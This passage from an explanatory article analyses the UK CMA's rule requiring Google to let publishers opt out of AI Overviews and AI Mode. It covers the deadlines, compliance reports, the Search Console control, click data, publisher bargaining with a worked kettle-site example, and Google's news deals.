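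Withdrawing a page is also an odd remedy for a publisher that wants Google to correct a mistake. If an AI Overview misquotes a consumer magazine's review of a car seat, the magazine can remove the review from AI answers, but it loses the link as well. Google must explain how publishers can identify inaccurate attribution, which the CMA's August summary describes as explaining how they can "flag" it, but neither version requires Google to reply.

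The CMA's reasons for dropping the audit are weaker, because it had proposed the audit itself. In January it saw "intrinsic value" in an independent check because publishers didn't trust Google. Google called an outside audit inefficient and disproportionate, and said its internal processes should be enough. In June the CMA decided that Google's plan and reports made the audit unnecessary. But Google writes those itself, so they do little to address publishers' lack of trust.

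If the CMA has concerns about compliance, it can still order a report from an independent expert, demand information or open an investigation. An initial audit might have found a problem before anyone had reason to suspect one.

### Two deadlines

The rule came into force on 3 December 2026, except for page-level control over grounding in Search, which Google must provide by 3 March 2027. Most of the duties had a six-month deadline, including the controls over training and grounding, directory-level choice, explanations, data, attribution and the ban on penalties. However, the CMA's press release of 3 June said Google would have "nine months to implement all changes".

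For example, a newspaper that keeps its recipes in their own directory has been entitled since 3 December to withhold them all from grounding. If it wants to withhold one recipe and leave the rest in AI Overviews, it may have to wait until March. A newspaper whose subscriber articles share directories with free ones may also have to wait until then to withhold only the subscriber articles. In the meantime, it may have to either withhold free articles too or leave some subscriber articles available for grounding. Whether Google met the December deadline depends on the control it built.

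In January, the CMA proposed a six-month deadline for everything. It later allowed three more months for page-level control because Google said that would need extra engineering work. Putting page-level control in the rule itself also let the CMA set a separate deadline for it. The rule lasts until 10 October 2030, when Google's current designation ends, unless the CMA changes or withdraws it sooner. If the CMA designates Google again, it can carry the rule over.

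### How the CMA will check compliance

Google had to give the CMA a written plan and appoint a Nominated Officer, who is responsible for monitoring compliance, within a month of receiving the CMA's notice in June. The CMA's *Notice under Section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2026) also sets dates for regular reports:

| Period covered | Report due |
|---|---|
| 3 June to 3 December 2026 | 3 January 2027 |
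| 4 December 2026 to 3 June 2027 | 3 July 2027 |
| 4 June 2027 to 3 June 2028, then yearly | 3 July 2028, then yearly |

The first report covers six months of preparation but only one day with the rule in force. The July 2027 report will be the first with much information about how the controls work in practice, and it will cover only three months of page-level control.

Each report must describe the controls and how Google has tested them, for example by trying to make withheld pages appear in AI answers. Google also has to say how many publishers use each control, what it has done to avoid penalising them, and how it has dealt with concerns raised by others. The Nominated Officer must declare that they have taken reasonable steps to ensure the report is complete and accurate. The CMA expects to make Google publish a summary or a version without confidential information.

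Google had complained that reporting every six months was burdensome and would take resources away from innovation and investment in the UK. The CMA kept the six-month reports for the first year and will accept yearly ones after that if it is generally satisfied with Google's compliance.

The CMA also shortened the list of required data. The January proposal would have made Google report when a publisher's use of the controls had become part of a contract with Google. The final list doesn't mention these contracts, although the notes allow them. If Google pays large publishers to stay in its AI features, the number that opt out would be a less reliable guide to what publishers would do without payment. The CMA does plan to monitor deals between Google and publishers, and it can use its formal powers to get information about them.

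The CMA has to check compliance and assess whether the rule achieves its aims. It will look at which kinds of publishers use the controls, what stops others from using them, and whether publishers understand the information Google gives them. These details will be important because publishers that don't use the controls may be satisfied with Google's AI features, afraid to opt out, or unaware that they can.

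Publishers may see further action sooner than the CMA first indicated. During the consultation, the CMA planned to wait 12 months after imposing the rule before deciding whether to do more, according to its *Proposed Publisher CR roundtable summary*. By June it was ready to start that work earlier "if needed", but it didn't say how few deals or how large a loss of traffic would make that necessary.

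## How does the opt-out that Google built work?

Google put the opt-out in Search Console, so a site owner can leave AI Overviews and AI Mode without editing robots.txt or any page. Google includes every site in these features by default, even if its owner has never opened Search Console.

The control is under Settings, on a page called "Search generative AI". Google's *Search generative AI control*, the help page for it, lists three choices:

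- Include: Google can link to the site in its AI features and ground answers on its pages.
- Exclude: Google does neither, and the site gets no impressions or visits from these features.
- Inherit: part of a site follows the choice its owner has made for a larger part.

A site can't keep its link in an AI Overview while refusing to let Google use its words. This is reasonable, since the links are there to support the Overview's text.

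### Whole sites, directories and single pages

An owner makes the choice for a "property", Search Console's word for a site or part of a site registered there. A domain property covers everything under a domain name, while a URL-prefix property covers only addresses that start with a specified prefix, such as those in one directory.

Suppose a newspaper wants to keep its recipes out of AI answers but leave its news in. It can keep the domain property on "include", register the recipes directory as a second property and exclude that. A property for desserts inside the recipes directory would inherit the exclusion. The newspaper could instead exclude the whole domain and include only the news directory.

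The control works for directories as well as whole domains, although PPC Land calls it domain-level. Google had already documented this directory option by late July, and the CMA's rule has required it since 3 December.

Owners can easily miss parts of a site, though. A URL-prefix property for addresses with "www" doesn't cover the same addresses without it, and one for "https" addresses doesn't cover "http" ones. A domain property covers all these versions. The setting on a smaller property can also override the one for the whole site. If the newspaper's food team has set the recipes property to "include", the recipes stay in AI answers even after head office excludes the domain.

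Google's help page doesn't describe a separate setting for individual pages. An owner might be able to register one article's full address as a property, but doing that for thousands of subscriber articles would be impractical. Google has until 3 March 2027 to provide page-level control.

An exclusion generally takes a few days to work. Page tags such as nosnippet can take months longer because they have no effect until Googlebot fetches the page again, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Troubleshooting On Blocking Content From AI Mode & AI Overviews* (2025) explains. Google stores the new setting in Search Console, so it presumably doesn't have to recrawl each page to find it.

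### What an excluded site loses and keeps

The opt-out covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover. A site that opts out stays in ordinary search results and the Discover feed, according to the technology news site 9to5Google. The opt-out doesn't cover the Gemini app, so site owners who want to keep their pages out of Gemini's answers have to use Google-Extended.

Google's help page doesn't distinguish between users in different countries, so a British newspaper that opts out seems to disappear from AI answers in the United States as well as in the UK. This goes further than the CMA's rule, which covers only answers shown in the UK. But the newspaper apparently can't opt out only in the UK and keep using AI answers to find readers abroad.

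Google can still use an excluded site's pages to run the rest of Search, for example to help its systems understand the language of queries and web pages. It also warns owners that other sites' content will remain in the AI features and "may appear similar to yours".

Google says it doesn't use the choice as a ranking signal outside the AI features, but nobody appears to have published a proper test of this. The closest thing to one is Southern's November description of a single site that opted out. Clicks on the site's ordinary listings may have risen afterwards, whereas a penalty would tend to reduce them.

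But clicks measure ranking only indirectly. A site could drop from second place to third and still gain clicks that used to go to its link in the AI Overview.

A publisher with many similar directories could run a better test by excluding a random half of them and comparing how the average position of each half changed in ordinary results. This would detect a penalty on the excluded pages, but not one that Google applied to the whole site. Detecting a site-wide penalty would require comparing many sites that opted out with similar sites that stayed in.

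### Features that are hard to classify

The control works most clearly when an AI feature contains only an AI-written answer and its sources, but Google increasingly mixes AI and ordinary search results. For example, it now sometimes shows Top Stories, an ordinary search feature with a row of news headlines, inside an AI Overview. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, cites July data from NewzDash, which monitors news results. Of the UK results for trending news topics that included Top Stories, a sizeable minority showed it inside the AI Overview.

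The search analyst John Shehata expects the opt-out to "likely remove publishers from Top Stories inside AI Overviews", according to Search Engine Journal. Google hasn't confirmed this. Google says on its help page that AI features won't include links to excluded sites, which supports Shehata's reading if Google applies the sentence literally. But it doesn't explain there what happens when an ordinary feature, such as Top Stories, appears inside an AI one.

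This could be a serious loss for a newspaper, because it would give up a headline link it never thought of as AI. The loss would be smaller if Google also showed the story elsewhere on the page.

It is also unclear whether the CMA's rule would help, since it bans only adverse changes that Google makes because a site opted out. Google could argue that it moved Top Stories into the AI Overview to improve the page for users, and that the excluded site lost its headline only as a side effect.

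In Discover, a site can opt out of the AI features and keep its articles in the feed. But Google might still summarise the same story from other newspapers' coverage. A newspaper that opted out would then compete with a summary that doesn't link to it.

The control doesn't override an owner's choice to take part in other Google services, such as Google Ads or Merchant Center, where shops send Google their product information. A furniture shop's sofas may therefore still appear in an AI answer after the shop excludes its site, because Google got the details from the shop's product data and not from its pages. Most shops would probably welcome this.

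Google says the control affects "certain" AI features and that it expects to update the list as Search develops. The help page doesn't promise that an existing exclusion will cover each new feature from launch, although the CMA expects Google to extend the controls during development.

### Using it with nosnippet and Google-Extended

The new control works alongside the older ones. It covers grounding in Search's AI features, while Google-Extended covers training. Google now tells site owners on its help page to use Google-Extended if they want to limit the training of models that write answers in Search. Previously, Google-Extended did not stop Search from training its own models on a site's pages.

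| What the owner wants | What to use |
|---|---|
| Leave AI Overviews and AI Mode but keep text previews in ordinary results | "Exclude" in Search Console |
| Leave those features and refuse training | "Exclude", plus Google-Extended |
| Stay in those features but refuse training | "Include", plus Google-Extended |
| Keep one page's text out of AI answers before page-level control arrives | nosnippet on that page, which also removes its preview |
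| Leave Google's results completely | noindex |

The control solves most of the problem for a recipe site that wants people to find its lentil soup recipe in search and visit the site to read the method. If the owner excludes the site, Google can still show the page's description in ordinary results but can't base an AI Overview on the recipe. The exclusion should also cover the quantities in the page's structured data, which nosnippet didn't clearly cover. Google says content crawled from an excluded site isn't eligible as input for an AI response, and Googlebot crawls structured data along with the rest of the page.

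Some site owners added the nosnippet tag before June 2026 only to stay out of AI Overviews. They can now exclude their sites instead, but it is safer to do that first, wait a few days and then remove the tag. If they remove it before the exclusion takes effect, Google may crawl the page again and use it in an AI answer. Once the tag is gone, the page's preview in search results won't return until Googlebot fetches the page again.

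### Six months without click data

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls* explains that only UK sites could use the control when Google began acting on site owners' choices on 17 June. Google began extending it to sites in other countries in July, as the marketing agency Herdl also described. Google's help page still referred to a "subset of website owners" on 28 July, but by 31 August all sites worldwide could use the control.

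Google also launched two new reports on 3 June, one for AI features in Search and one for those in Discover. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) describes what owners could see:

- how often Google showed links to their site in AI features
- which pages it showed
- which countries the users were in
- which devices they used, for Search but not Discover
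- how the figures changed by hour, day, week or month

The reports didn't include click data, so site owners couldn't tell from them how much traffic they would risk by opting out. An owner could roughly find out only by opting out, as the one in Southern's article did.

Google said in June that it would add more metrics over time. In early October, SEO specialist Tom Pool noticed that some links in AI Overviews carried an extra label, "st_source=ai_overview", which would let a site recognise visits from AI Overviews in its own records. But Schwartz (2026) tried several browsers and couldn't reproduce it, so this was probably a small test (*Google Testing Appending URL Tracking Parameters To Links In AI Overviews*).

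*Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google still had nothing to announce about adding more AI data a month before the legal deadline. On 30 November, *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen* (Dobler, 2026) advised German site owners to check how much of their traffic came from the UK, because Google's duty to report clicks applied only to users there.

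### What Google delivered in December

Google went further the next day, 1 December, two days before the deadline. It began adding clicks and click-through rates to the AI reports for sites worldwide, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *New Google Search Console Generative Al Click, Query & Impression Share Data*. Google described this as the start of a rollout, so some sites may have had to wait.

Google also announced query groups, which sort the searches that led to a site's appearance into topics. Site owners won't see the individual searches because, Google says, so many are unique that it can't show them and still protect users' privacy. An "impression share" figure is also coming, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*.

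Along with the new data, Google said its AI features send "billions of clicks to the web every week". AI Overviews alone had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in June, so if "billions" means between two and five billion, that is roughly one or two clicks per user per week. The figure doesn't measure how many clicks the same people would have made without AI answers.

Google added that among sites with daily impressions in Search's AI features, half get a higher click-through rate from those features than from Search overall. But in an early check of ten sites, the combined click-through rate from AI Overviews and AI Mode was less than half the rate from web search (Southern, 2026, *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*).

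Both results can be true because Google counts sites, while a combined rate gives more weight to sites with more impressions. Suppose a small site gets 10 clicks from 100 impressions in AI features, a rate of 10%, compared with 5% in Search overall. A large site gets 1,000 clicks from 100,000 impressions in AI features, a rate of 1%, compared with 4% overall. Half of these sites have a higher click rate in AI features, but their combined rate there is about 1%. Ten sites are also far too few to represent the web.

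Wilson-Beales, who writes a newsletter for publishers, looked at a separate group of websites and also found that most had lower click-through rates in AI features than overall. Between the two periods compared, AI impressions in Search rose on every site, while click-through rates fell on most. Wilson-Beales doesn't consider these sites a fair sample either, but the results are a good reason for publishers to check their own figures before relying on Google's.

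The gap was wider in Discover, where AI features accounted for a large share of impressions but a much smaller share of clicks on most of the publishers' sites that Wilson-Beales checked. Summaries in Discover may satisfy readers before they open the article, or Google may show the summaries mainly on stories that would have attracted few clicks anyway. The report doesn't contain enough information to distinguish between these explanations.

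The new figures have other gaps. Google doesn't say whether they include clicks on Top Stories headlines inside AI Overviews. If those clicks are included, a newspaper may think readers are following its citations when they are clicking on headlines. AI data also isn't available through Search Console's API, so site owners have to view it in Search Console or export it by hand. This will be a nuisance for large publishers that usually analyse their traffic with other software.

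Even so, the data make the opt-out a much better-informed choice. A magazine can add up its clicks from AI features to see how much traffic it would risk by opting out. As Wilson-Beales points out, the actual loss could be smaller, since some of these readers would come through ordinary results instead.

### A label for visits from the UK

The CMA's rule also requires an easy way to identify visits from AI features. Since 1 December, Google has added "googsrc=ai-uk" to the page's address when someone in the UK follows an unpaid link in one of these features. According to Google's documentation, quoted by Schwartz (2026) in *Google Added googsrc=ai-uk To UK Google Search AI Features*, the label does not affect crawling, indexing or ranking. Google uses the same label for AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover.

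The label lets a site connect a visit with what the reader does next, such as subscribing, so the site can check Google's claim about higher-quality visits. Search Console can't do this because its click data doesn't cover what readers do after they reach the site.

The label is limited to users in the UK, while the click data in Search Console is worldwide. An American newspaper can therefore study only its British AI visitors in detail. For publishers with few British readers, the sample may be too small or too unusual to be useful.

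The label had technical problems in its first days. Marie Haynes, an SEO consultant, found that Google Analytics, which measures website traffic, grouped the labelled visits with ordinary search traffic, so site owners need to filter for the label themselves. Gerry White, another SEO specialist, reported that the label interfered with Cloudflare's caching, which speeds up sites by storing copies of their pages. A caching system may treat the labelled address as a new page and request it from the site's server again.

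People can also copy a labelled address and share it. If someone opens an article from an AI Overview and ten friends then open the link they share, all eleven visits may carry the label, although only one came from Google. Search Engine Journal's *Google's UK AI Click Tag Is Already Showing Up In Shared Links* (2026) reports that people had begun sharing labelled links by 4 December. A site can reduce the error by also checking the referrer, the information a browser usually sends about the page a visitor came from.

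Excluded sites could use the label as a limited check on Google. Once the exclusion takes effect, a site should get no new labelled visits from Google. If many such visits continue and the referrer confirms that they came from Google, the exclusion may not be working. But the site's records would not show whether Google had grounded an answer on its pages without displaying a link.

The table compares the duties in the CMA's rule with what Google offered in early December 2026.

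| Legal duty | What Google offers |
|---|---|
| Let publishers withhold a site or directory from grounding in Search's AI features | The Search Console control, for domains and directories |
| Let them withhold single pages from grounding, by 3 March 2027 | No dedicated control yet; nosnippet works for one page but removes its preview |
| Let them refuse training, including fine-tuning, for Search's AI features | Google-Extended |
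| Let them refuse training and grounding outside Search | Google-Extended, with one choice for both |
| Not get around a publisher's choice | A statement that content crawled from an excluded site can't be input for AI answers; the control's help page doesn't mention copies from other suppliers |
| Not penalise publishers for opting out | A statement that the choice isn't a ranking signal outside the AI features; no proper public test |
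| Explain how Google uses content and what the controls do | A help page for the control, which leaves the treatment of Top Stories unclear |
| Report impressions, clicks and click-through rates | All three, for sites worldwide, with AI Overviews and AI Mode combined |
| Make visits from AI features easy to identify | The "googsrc=ai-uk" label, for users in the UK |
| Credit sources clearly and accurately | Links within answers and website previews, both of which Google had expanded by June |
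| Explain how Google credits sources and measures accuracy | Not covered on the control's help page |

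## Do publishers use the opt-out, and does it help them bargain?

Many publishers spent the autumn of 2026 waiting for click data before trying the opt-out. Google began supplying the data on 1 December, so they have had only a few days to act on it. The CMA hoped the opt-out would also help publishers that don't use it, because being able to leave could help them negotiate payment. That is most likely to work for a publisher whose material Google can't easily replace.

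### Who has tried it?

Soon after the CMA's decision in June, Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* reported that many in the industry expected very few publishers to opt out. Paul Bannister of Raptive doubted that anyone would. He dismissed the control as a switch over where Google shows AI answers, but opting out also keeps a site's pages out of grounding. Phil Andraos, general manager of Reuters Digital, said there wasn't enough data for a quick decision and that Reuters would probably run tests.

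At a Press Gazette event in London on 30 June, Eugene Huang of the AI company Prorata said it would be a "travesty" if none of the publishers there opted out (Tobitt, 2026, *‘Travesty’ if publishers don’t take up chance to opt out of Google*). Huang argued that publishers who waited 18 months or three years might by then have lost so much traffic that they wouldn't dare to experiment. Prorata, which sponsored the discussion, promises publishers a share of revenue from AI answers, so it benefits if they look for alternatives to Google.

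Owen Meredith, who runs public policy at the Daily Mail, also thought publishers should look to use their new right when he discussed their bargaining power. But Carly Steven, the paper's director of ecommerce, whose work depends on readers visiting its site, said in October that it still mattered to be "on the surfaces where users are".

Steven's remark comes from *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), which summarises a later Digiday report. In the same report, Chris Dicker, chief executive of Candr Media, which owns the product review site Trusted Reviews, said "Everyone is holding off". Publishers didn't want to switch off a large part of their activity without knowing how much traffic it brought. Josh Muncke, who leads generative AI work at The Economist Group, said his team hadn't tested the control yet.

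"Everyone" was an exaggeration, since at least one site had opted out by November to measure its traffic from AI features. Its owner put that traffic at about a fifth of the site's clicks from Google. But Dicker's explanation is convincing for publishers that depend on shopping. He expected the click data just before Black Friday, when these publishers avoid risky changes. The data came four days after Black Friday, while Christmas shopping was still under way, so many of them will probably wait until January.

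News publishers had another reason to hesitate before opting out. *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* (Southern, 2026) explained that they might lose their Top Stories links inside AI Overviews.

Digiday expected subscription-based and niche publishers to experiment with the opt-out first. A newspaper funded by subscriptions can accept losing some casual readers if that makes its articles more valuable to people who pay, but an advertising-funded site loses revenue with every lost visit.

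Some large publishers had already taken stronger steps outside Search by blocking Google-Extended, an executive told Digiday. The executive also said that nearly everyone had modelled leaving Google's index completely. In July another executive said they would cut Google off tomorrow if the decision were theirs, according to Digiday's *Media Briefing*, but the briefing expected most publishers to stay. Modelling a departure takes little effort, so these plans are better evidence of publishers' anger than of what they will do.

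Google's first compliance report to the CMA, due on 3 January 2027, must include the number of publishers using each control. But publishers had no click data for almost all of the period the report covers. Stuart Forrest, formerly of the magazine publisher Bauer Media, fears that Google will present low use as proof that publishers are happy with AI search. Low use would be weak evidence of that, since publishers also stay in AI search because they lack information or fear losing ground to competitors.

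### Why a threat to leave might make Google pay

A threat to leave Google's AI features is easier to believe than a threat to leave Search, because it costs the publisher less.

Before the January consultation, a few publishers told the CMA that they expected to use the control or rely on it in negotiations. One called withholding consent its main leverage. The CMA reasoned that Google had the money and the motive to strike deals with "key publishers", because losing their content could make its AI answers worse. It noted that Google had already paid for some content, for example in a deal with Reddit.

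But Reddit is unusual because it holds an enormous number of conversations that Google would struggle to find elsewhere. A recipe site can therefore learn little from the deal about its own prospects.

The CMA expected the opt-out to have a "disciplining role" on Google even if publishers rarely used it, much as a worker with another job offer may get a raise without resigning. Low take-up alone therefore doesn't show that the opt-out fails to help publishers bargain. But the threat to opt out has to be believable, and Google is unlikely to believe it from a publisher that would mainly hurt itself by doing so.

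The CMA accepted that opting out could hurt publishers. It was somewhat reassured by Google's data on searches with an AI Overview, which compared clicks on ordinary links with clicks inside the overview. The CMA redacted the figures, but it expected people to keep relying significantly on ordinary links, at least for the foreseeable future.

In June the CMA also argued that page-level control would let more publishers make a realistic threat to withhold content. Many publishers have some pages that they can't risk withdrawing, but with page-level control they could withhold only the others.

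### Two rival sites

To see when opting out helps a publisher, suppose two sites, A and B, have published the only thorough tests of electric kettles. People ask Google for the best kettle 10,000 times a month, and Google shows an AI Overview that draws on both tests. Each site gets 1,000 visits a month from its ordinary link and 200 from its link in the AI Overview.

If only A opts out, Google writes the AI Overview from B's test alone, and B gets 300 visits from it. A loses its 200 visits from the overview, but 50 of those visitors click on A's ordinary link instead.

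If both sites opt out, Google has no good source left and shows no AI Overview. More people then click on ordinary links, which bring each site 1,800 visits. An increase of this size is plausible, since hiding the AI Overview in Agarwal and Sen's experiment nearly doubled clicks on the top ordinary result.

| Who opts out | Visits to A | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Only A | 1,050 | 1,300 |
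| Only B | 1,300 | 1,050 |
| Both | 1,800 | 1,800 |

Site A loses 150 visits a month by leaving alone, but both sites gain 600 by leaving together. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, where cooperation works best but only if the others cooperate too. The difficulty is getting both sites to leave. Once they have, neither has a reason to return alone, because its visits would fall from 1,800 to 1,300.

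If A has to choose without knowing what B will do, leaving gets it 150 fewer visits than staying if B stays, and 500 more if B leaves. Leaving is therefore worthwhile if A thinks B is more than about 23% likely to leave too (150 ÷ 650). That isn't a demanding condition for two sites that know each other well.

Coordinating a withdrawal becomes much harder with more sites. Suppose 20 sites have tested kettles, and Google can write a good AI Overview from any one of them. Even if each of the other 19 is independently 90% likely to leave, the chance that all of them do is only about 14%. An explicit agreement would help, but competitors who agree to withdraw together could breach competition law.

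The example also shows why publishers cared so much about the default, which could decide the outcome for two sites like these. Under opt-in, A and B would both start outside the AI Overview with 1,800 visits each, and neither would join unless Google made it worthwhile. Under opt-out, they both start inside, and neither wants to leave first. Digiday reported, however, that Will Hayter, the CMA's executive director for digital markets, said the debate over opt-in and opt-out was overblown and that Google could in principle comply with either.

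### What Google would have to pay

Now suppose both kettle sites have left, and each earns £20 from 1,000 visits. If Google wants its AI Overview back and approaches B alone, it has to offer slightly more than £12 a month to make up for the 600 visits B will lose once both sites are back.

Once B is in the AI Overview, A will return without payment, because it gets 1,200 visits inside the overview and only 1,050 outside. If the two sites had negotiated together, Google would have had to offer them more than £24 to make up for the visits they both lost. By dealing with B alone, Google gets both sites for half that amount.

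Tobitt reports that publishers at the Press Gazette event worried that some might break ranks for quick cash or for fear of missing out. Huang mentioned reports that OpenAI wanted deals with the top two publishers in each market and would leave out the rest.

These sums are the least that the sites would accept. The most that Google would pay depends on how much the AI Overview is worth to it, which isn't given in the example. If Google earns about as much from a page of ordinary results, it may stop showing the AI Overview for kettles. A and B would then get their visits back but no payment. Many publishers would be content with that, though some hope for licensing income.

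### What would change the result?

The result depends most on whether Google can find a substitute. If A had published the only good test, it could opt out by itself and get 1,800 visits, so it wouldn't need B's help. If a third site with an adequate test didn't opt out, Google could keep its AI Overview, and A and B would get about 1,050 visits each even if they both opted out.

Many real cases probably fall in between. Google might find a weaker source and show a vaguer AI Overview, which would send more readers to the ordinary links, but fewer than if it showed no overview. In the example, if only A leaves, it breaks even when the vaguer overview brings it another 150 visits.

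Meredith argued that publishers' bargaining power also depends on their links appearing above the AI Overview when their pages are the most relevant result, and that the CMA's fair ranking rule should require this. If Google did so, a site would lose fewer readers to the overview and could opt out with less risk. But the rule requires ranking to be objective, which may not mean placing those links above the overview.

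Sites may also care about more than visits. A newspaper, for example, may opt out to protect its subscriptions or its reputation. Muncke expects publishers to divide into those that draw readers to their own sites and those that make their material easy for AI services to find. The first group can threaten to opt out much more convincingly.

Publishers have less to bargain with over training because they can withhold new articles but can't take back those Google has already used. Jason Kint of Digital Content Next complained that the CMA's rule affects only future use, when Google has already trained models on a vast amount of publishers' work.

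### Google's deals with news publishers

Google was already paying some news publishers before the opt-out existed. In December 2025 it announced a pilot of AI features in Google News, including AI-written overviews of articles on the publishers' own Google News pages. The first partners included Der Spiegel, El País, The Guardian, The Times of India and The Washington Post, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google News AI-Powered Article Overviews Go Live For Some Publishers* (2025). Tobitt (2026) reported in *Google promises 'more focused deals' with news publishers* that the Financial Times had joined by February 2026, when a Google executive promised "more focused deals".

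The contracts are secret. In the month Google announced the pilot, the media consultant David Buttle compared it to Google News Showcase, an earlier programme under which Google paid publishers for a product that few readers saw (Buttle, 2025, *Google’s AI deals repeat Showcase playbook*). He thought Google was again paying for something minor, and that its real aims were to secure access to content and head off regulation. Buttle later founded SPUR, a coalition of news publishers working on standards for AI companies.

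Buttle noticed that Google described its commercial partnerships as paying for "extended display rights" and ways of delivering content, rather than for using content in AI. His point is reasonable, but he inferred Google's motives from a public announcement. Two of the partners, the Guardian's owner and the Financial Times, asked the CMA for a stricter rule during the consultation, so if Google meant to silence its partners, it had little success with these two.

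In June 2026, The Information reported, citing one unnamed source, that Google was taking a tough line in negotiations with publishers. According to a summary of the report in PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training*, Google was offering promotion in Google News and the Gemini assistant in return for broad rights to publishers' content, possibly including the right to train models on it. The source also said that publishers that refused would eventually lose the annual fee they received for appearing in Google News, because Google planned to end the older programme.

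In July, a subheading on Tobitt's article about the London event said that new Google deals "mean publishers can't opt out". The article says only that Google had reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from the pilot if they opted out of AI Overviews, and links to a New York Post report. PYMNTS doesn't mention any such condition. Google may have made staying in AI Overviews a condition of payment. In that case, a publisher could still opt out but would give up the money.

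Such a condition would probably be compatible with the CMA's rule, which leaves Google free to pay publishers to stay.

But it matters whether the money is new. Suppose a newspaper gets £100,000 a year under the old programme, and Google offers £110,000 under the new one in exchange for AI rights as well. If the newspaper accepts, it gains £10,000 for those rights, but if it refuses, it loses the whole £100,000 when the old programme ends. Google hasn't published the real fees, so outsiders can't tell how realistic this example is.

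A Google spokesperson told The Information that the company was expanding its partnerships as people's news preferences changed, and was working with a wide range of publishers to explore how AI could "drive more engaged audiences". Google also says it has had commercial partnerships with more than 3,000 publications, platforms and content providers over the past few years. The statement doesn't address the reported terms on training or the opt-out.

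### Enough traffic to stay

Google can also keep publishers in its AI features without paying them. By autumn 2026 it had made links in AI Overviews and AI Mode more prominent, added rows of timely articles, and promoted Preferred Sources, which lets people choose publishers they want to see more often. Google said use of Preferred Sources had grown sevenfold during the year.

Buttle thinks these changes are part of a strategy. As Abu-Fadel paraphrases him, Google wants to send publishers just enough visitors to persuade them to stay in its AI products, without having to offer them anything else. The Google executive who promised more deals in February, however, said that discussions with publishers were leading to product changes.

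Both accounts could be true, because Google might improve its links in response to complaints and also hope that this will keep publishers from opting out. In the kettle example, a site that opts out on its own gets back only 50 visits a month through its ordinary link, so Google can give it a reason to stay by sending it just over 50 from the AI Overview. If both sites opted out together, Google would have to send each of them 800 visits a month to match what they would get.

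Better links would still be a benefit of the opt-out if it caused them. The CMA predicted that publishers' ability to opt out would push Google to credit them better as well as pay them. But it is hard to say how much the threat of publishers leaving contributed, because Google had commercial reasons to improve its links anyway and the CMA's rule separately requires it to credit sources.

Buttle also argued that publishers may hesitate to opt out because one setting covers several features, including AI summaries in Discover. A publisher might benefit from Discover's summaries but be hurt by AI Overviews, and it would have to give up both to opt out of either.

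### If payment does not follow

The CMA says it will closely monitor whether publishers can secure fair payment and will, if needed, bring forward work on "a fair exchange of value" between them and Google. One sign it will look for is new deals between Google and publishers. It shouldn't just count these deals, because they may replace Google's older News payments. It would need to know how much of the money is new, which rights Google gets and whether small publishers get anything. The CMA has also invited publishers to comment on Google's changes.

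The further measures could include requiring Google to offer fair and reasonable terms, including on payment. The CMA had put this in a second category of work, to begin at least 12 months later. The press regulator Impress and the Independent Media Association called the delay "not only disappointing but dangerous". The News Media Association warned that the delay could leave the imbalance in bargaining power unresolved.

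A payment rule would take time, because the CMA would have to consult on it and show that it was proportionate. As a last resort under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, if a firm breached the rule and ordinary enforcement failed, the CMA could take a final offer on payment from each side and pick one. This discourages both sides from making extreme offers.

The CMA would also have to decide what counts as fair. Buttle wants Google to pay publishers each time it uses their content in an AI answer, rather than pay a flat fee. Prorata's method divides payment according to each publisher's contribution, so a site that supplied 40% of an answer would get 40% of the publishers' share. Muncke thinks measurement is less of a problem than getting AI companies to release the data. SPUR, which The Economist has joined, has proposed a standard format for reporting how AI companies use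 content, but it won't help publishers much if Google doesn't adopt it.

Magali Eben, a competition lawyer at the University of Glasgow, questions whether competition law can solve the problem. Eben sees the difficulty of funding online content as structural, according to *New working paper* (2026), a summary from CREATe, the university's research centre. Eben also asks whether regulators are trying to reshape negotiations without fully accounting for what publishers will eventually be entitled to under copyright law.

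That uncertainty affects the price. If the law required Google to have a licence for AI answers, a publisher could go to court if talks failed. Otherwise, it could only withdraw its pages, which the kettle example suggests is a weak alternative for any site that Google can replace.

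## Are other countries demanding the same from Google?

The European Union may yet demand something similar, but US courts have so far refused to. Google chose to offer the same opt-out worldwide, a plan that Stan (2026) reported in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* the day after the CMA imposed its rule. Sites outside the UK can therefore use the opt-out, but they have much less legal protection if Google stops offering it there.

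### What a site outside the UK lacks

If a Spanish newspaper excludes its site in Search Console, its articles disappear from Google's AI answers in both the UK and Spain. The CMA's rule requires this in the UK, but in Spain it happens only because of Google's own policy. Google could therefore withdraw the control for answers shown in Spain without breaking the UK rule.

A Spanish newspaper has slightly more protection against penalties, because the CMA also banned Google from retaliating abroad against sites that opt out in the UK. Google's control currently applies worldwide, so a newspaper that uses it also opts out in the UK, and the ban probably protects it even in Spain. But if Google created a separate Spanish setting and ranked the sites that used it lower, the ban wouldn't obviously apply. The newspaper would also have to rely on a British regulator to fix a problem in Spanish search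 results.

Google now reports clicks from AI features to sites worldwide, but the law requires this only for users in the UK. Google could therefore stop reporting the newspaper's clicks from users in Spain, and it already limits its label for AI visits to UK users.

Google has good reasons to keep the opt-out available worldwide. Running separate systems for different countries would cost money, and removing the opt-out for European publishers would be risky while the EU is investigating how Google treats them.

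### The EU investigation

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened its investigation into Google's AI search summaries on 9 December 2025, seven weeks before Google said it was exploring an opt-out. *EU opens antitrust inquiry over Google's AI search summaries* (Sinico, 2025) described two possible breaches: paying publishers too little, and setting unfair conditions for keeping their content out of the summaries.

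The European Commission is relying on Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which bans the abuse of a dominant position. Dominance itself is legal, so the Commission has to show that Google abused it. The CMA didn't have to show any wrongdoing before it imposed its rule.

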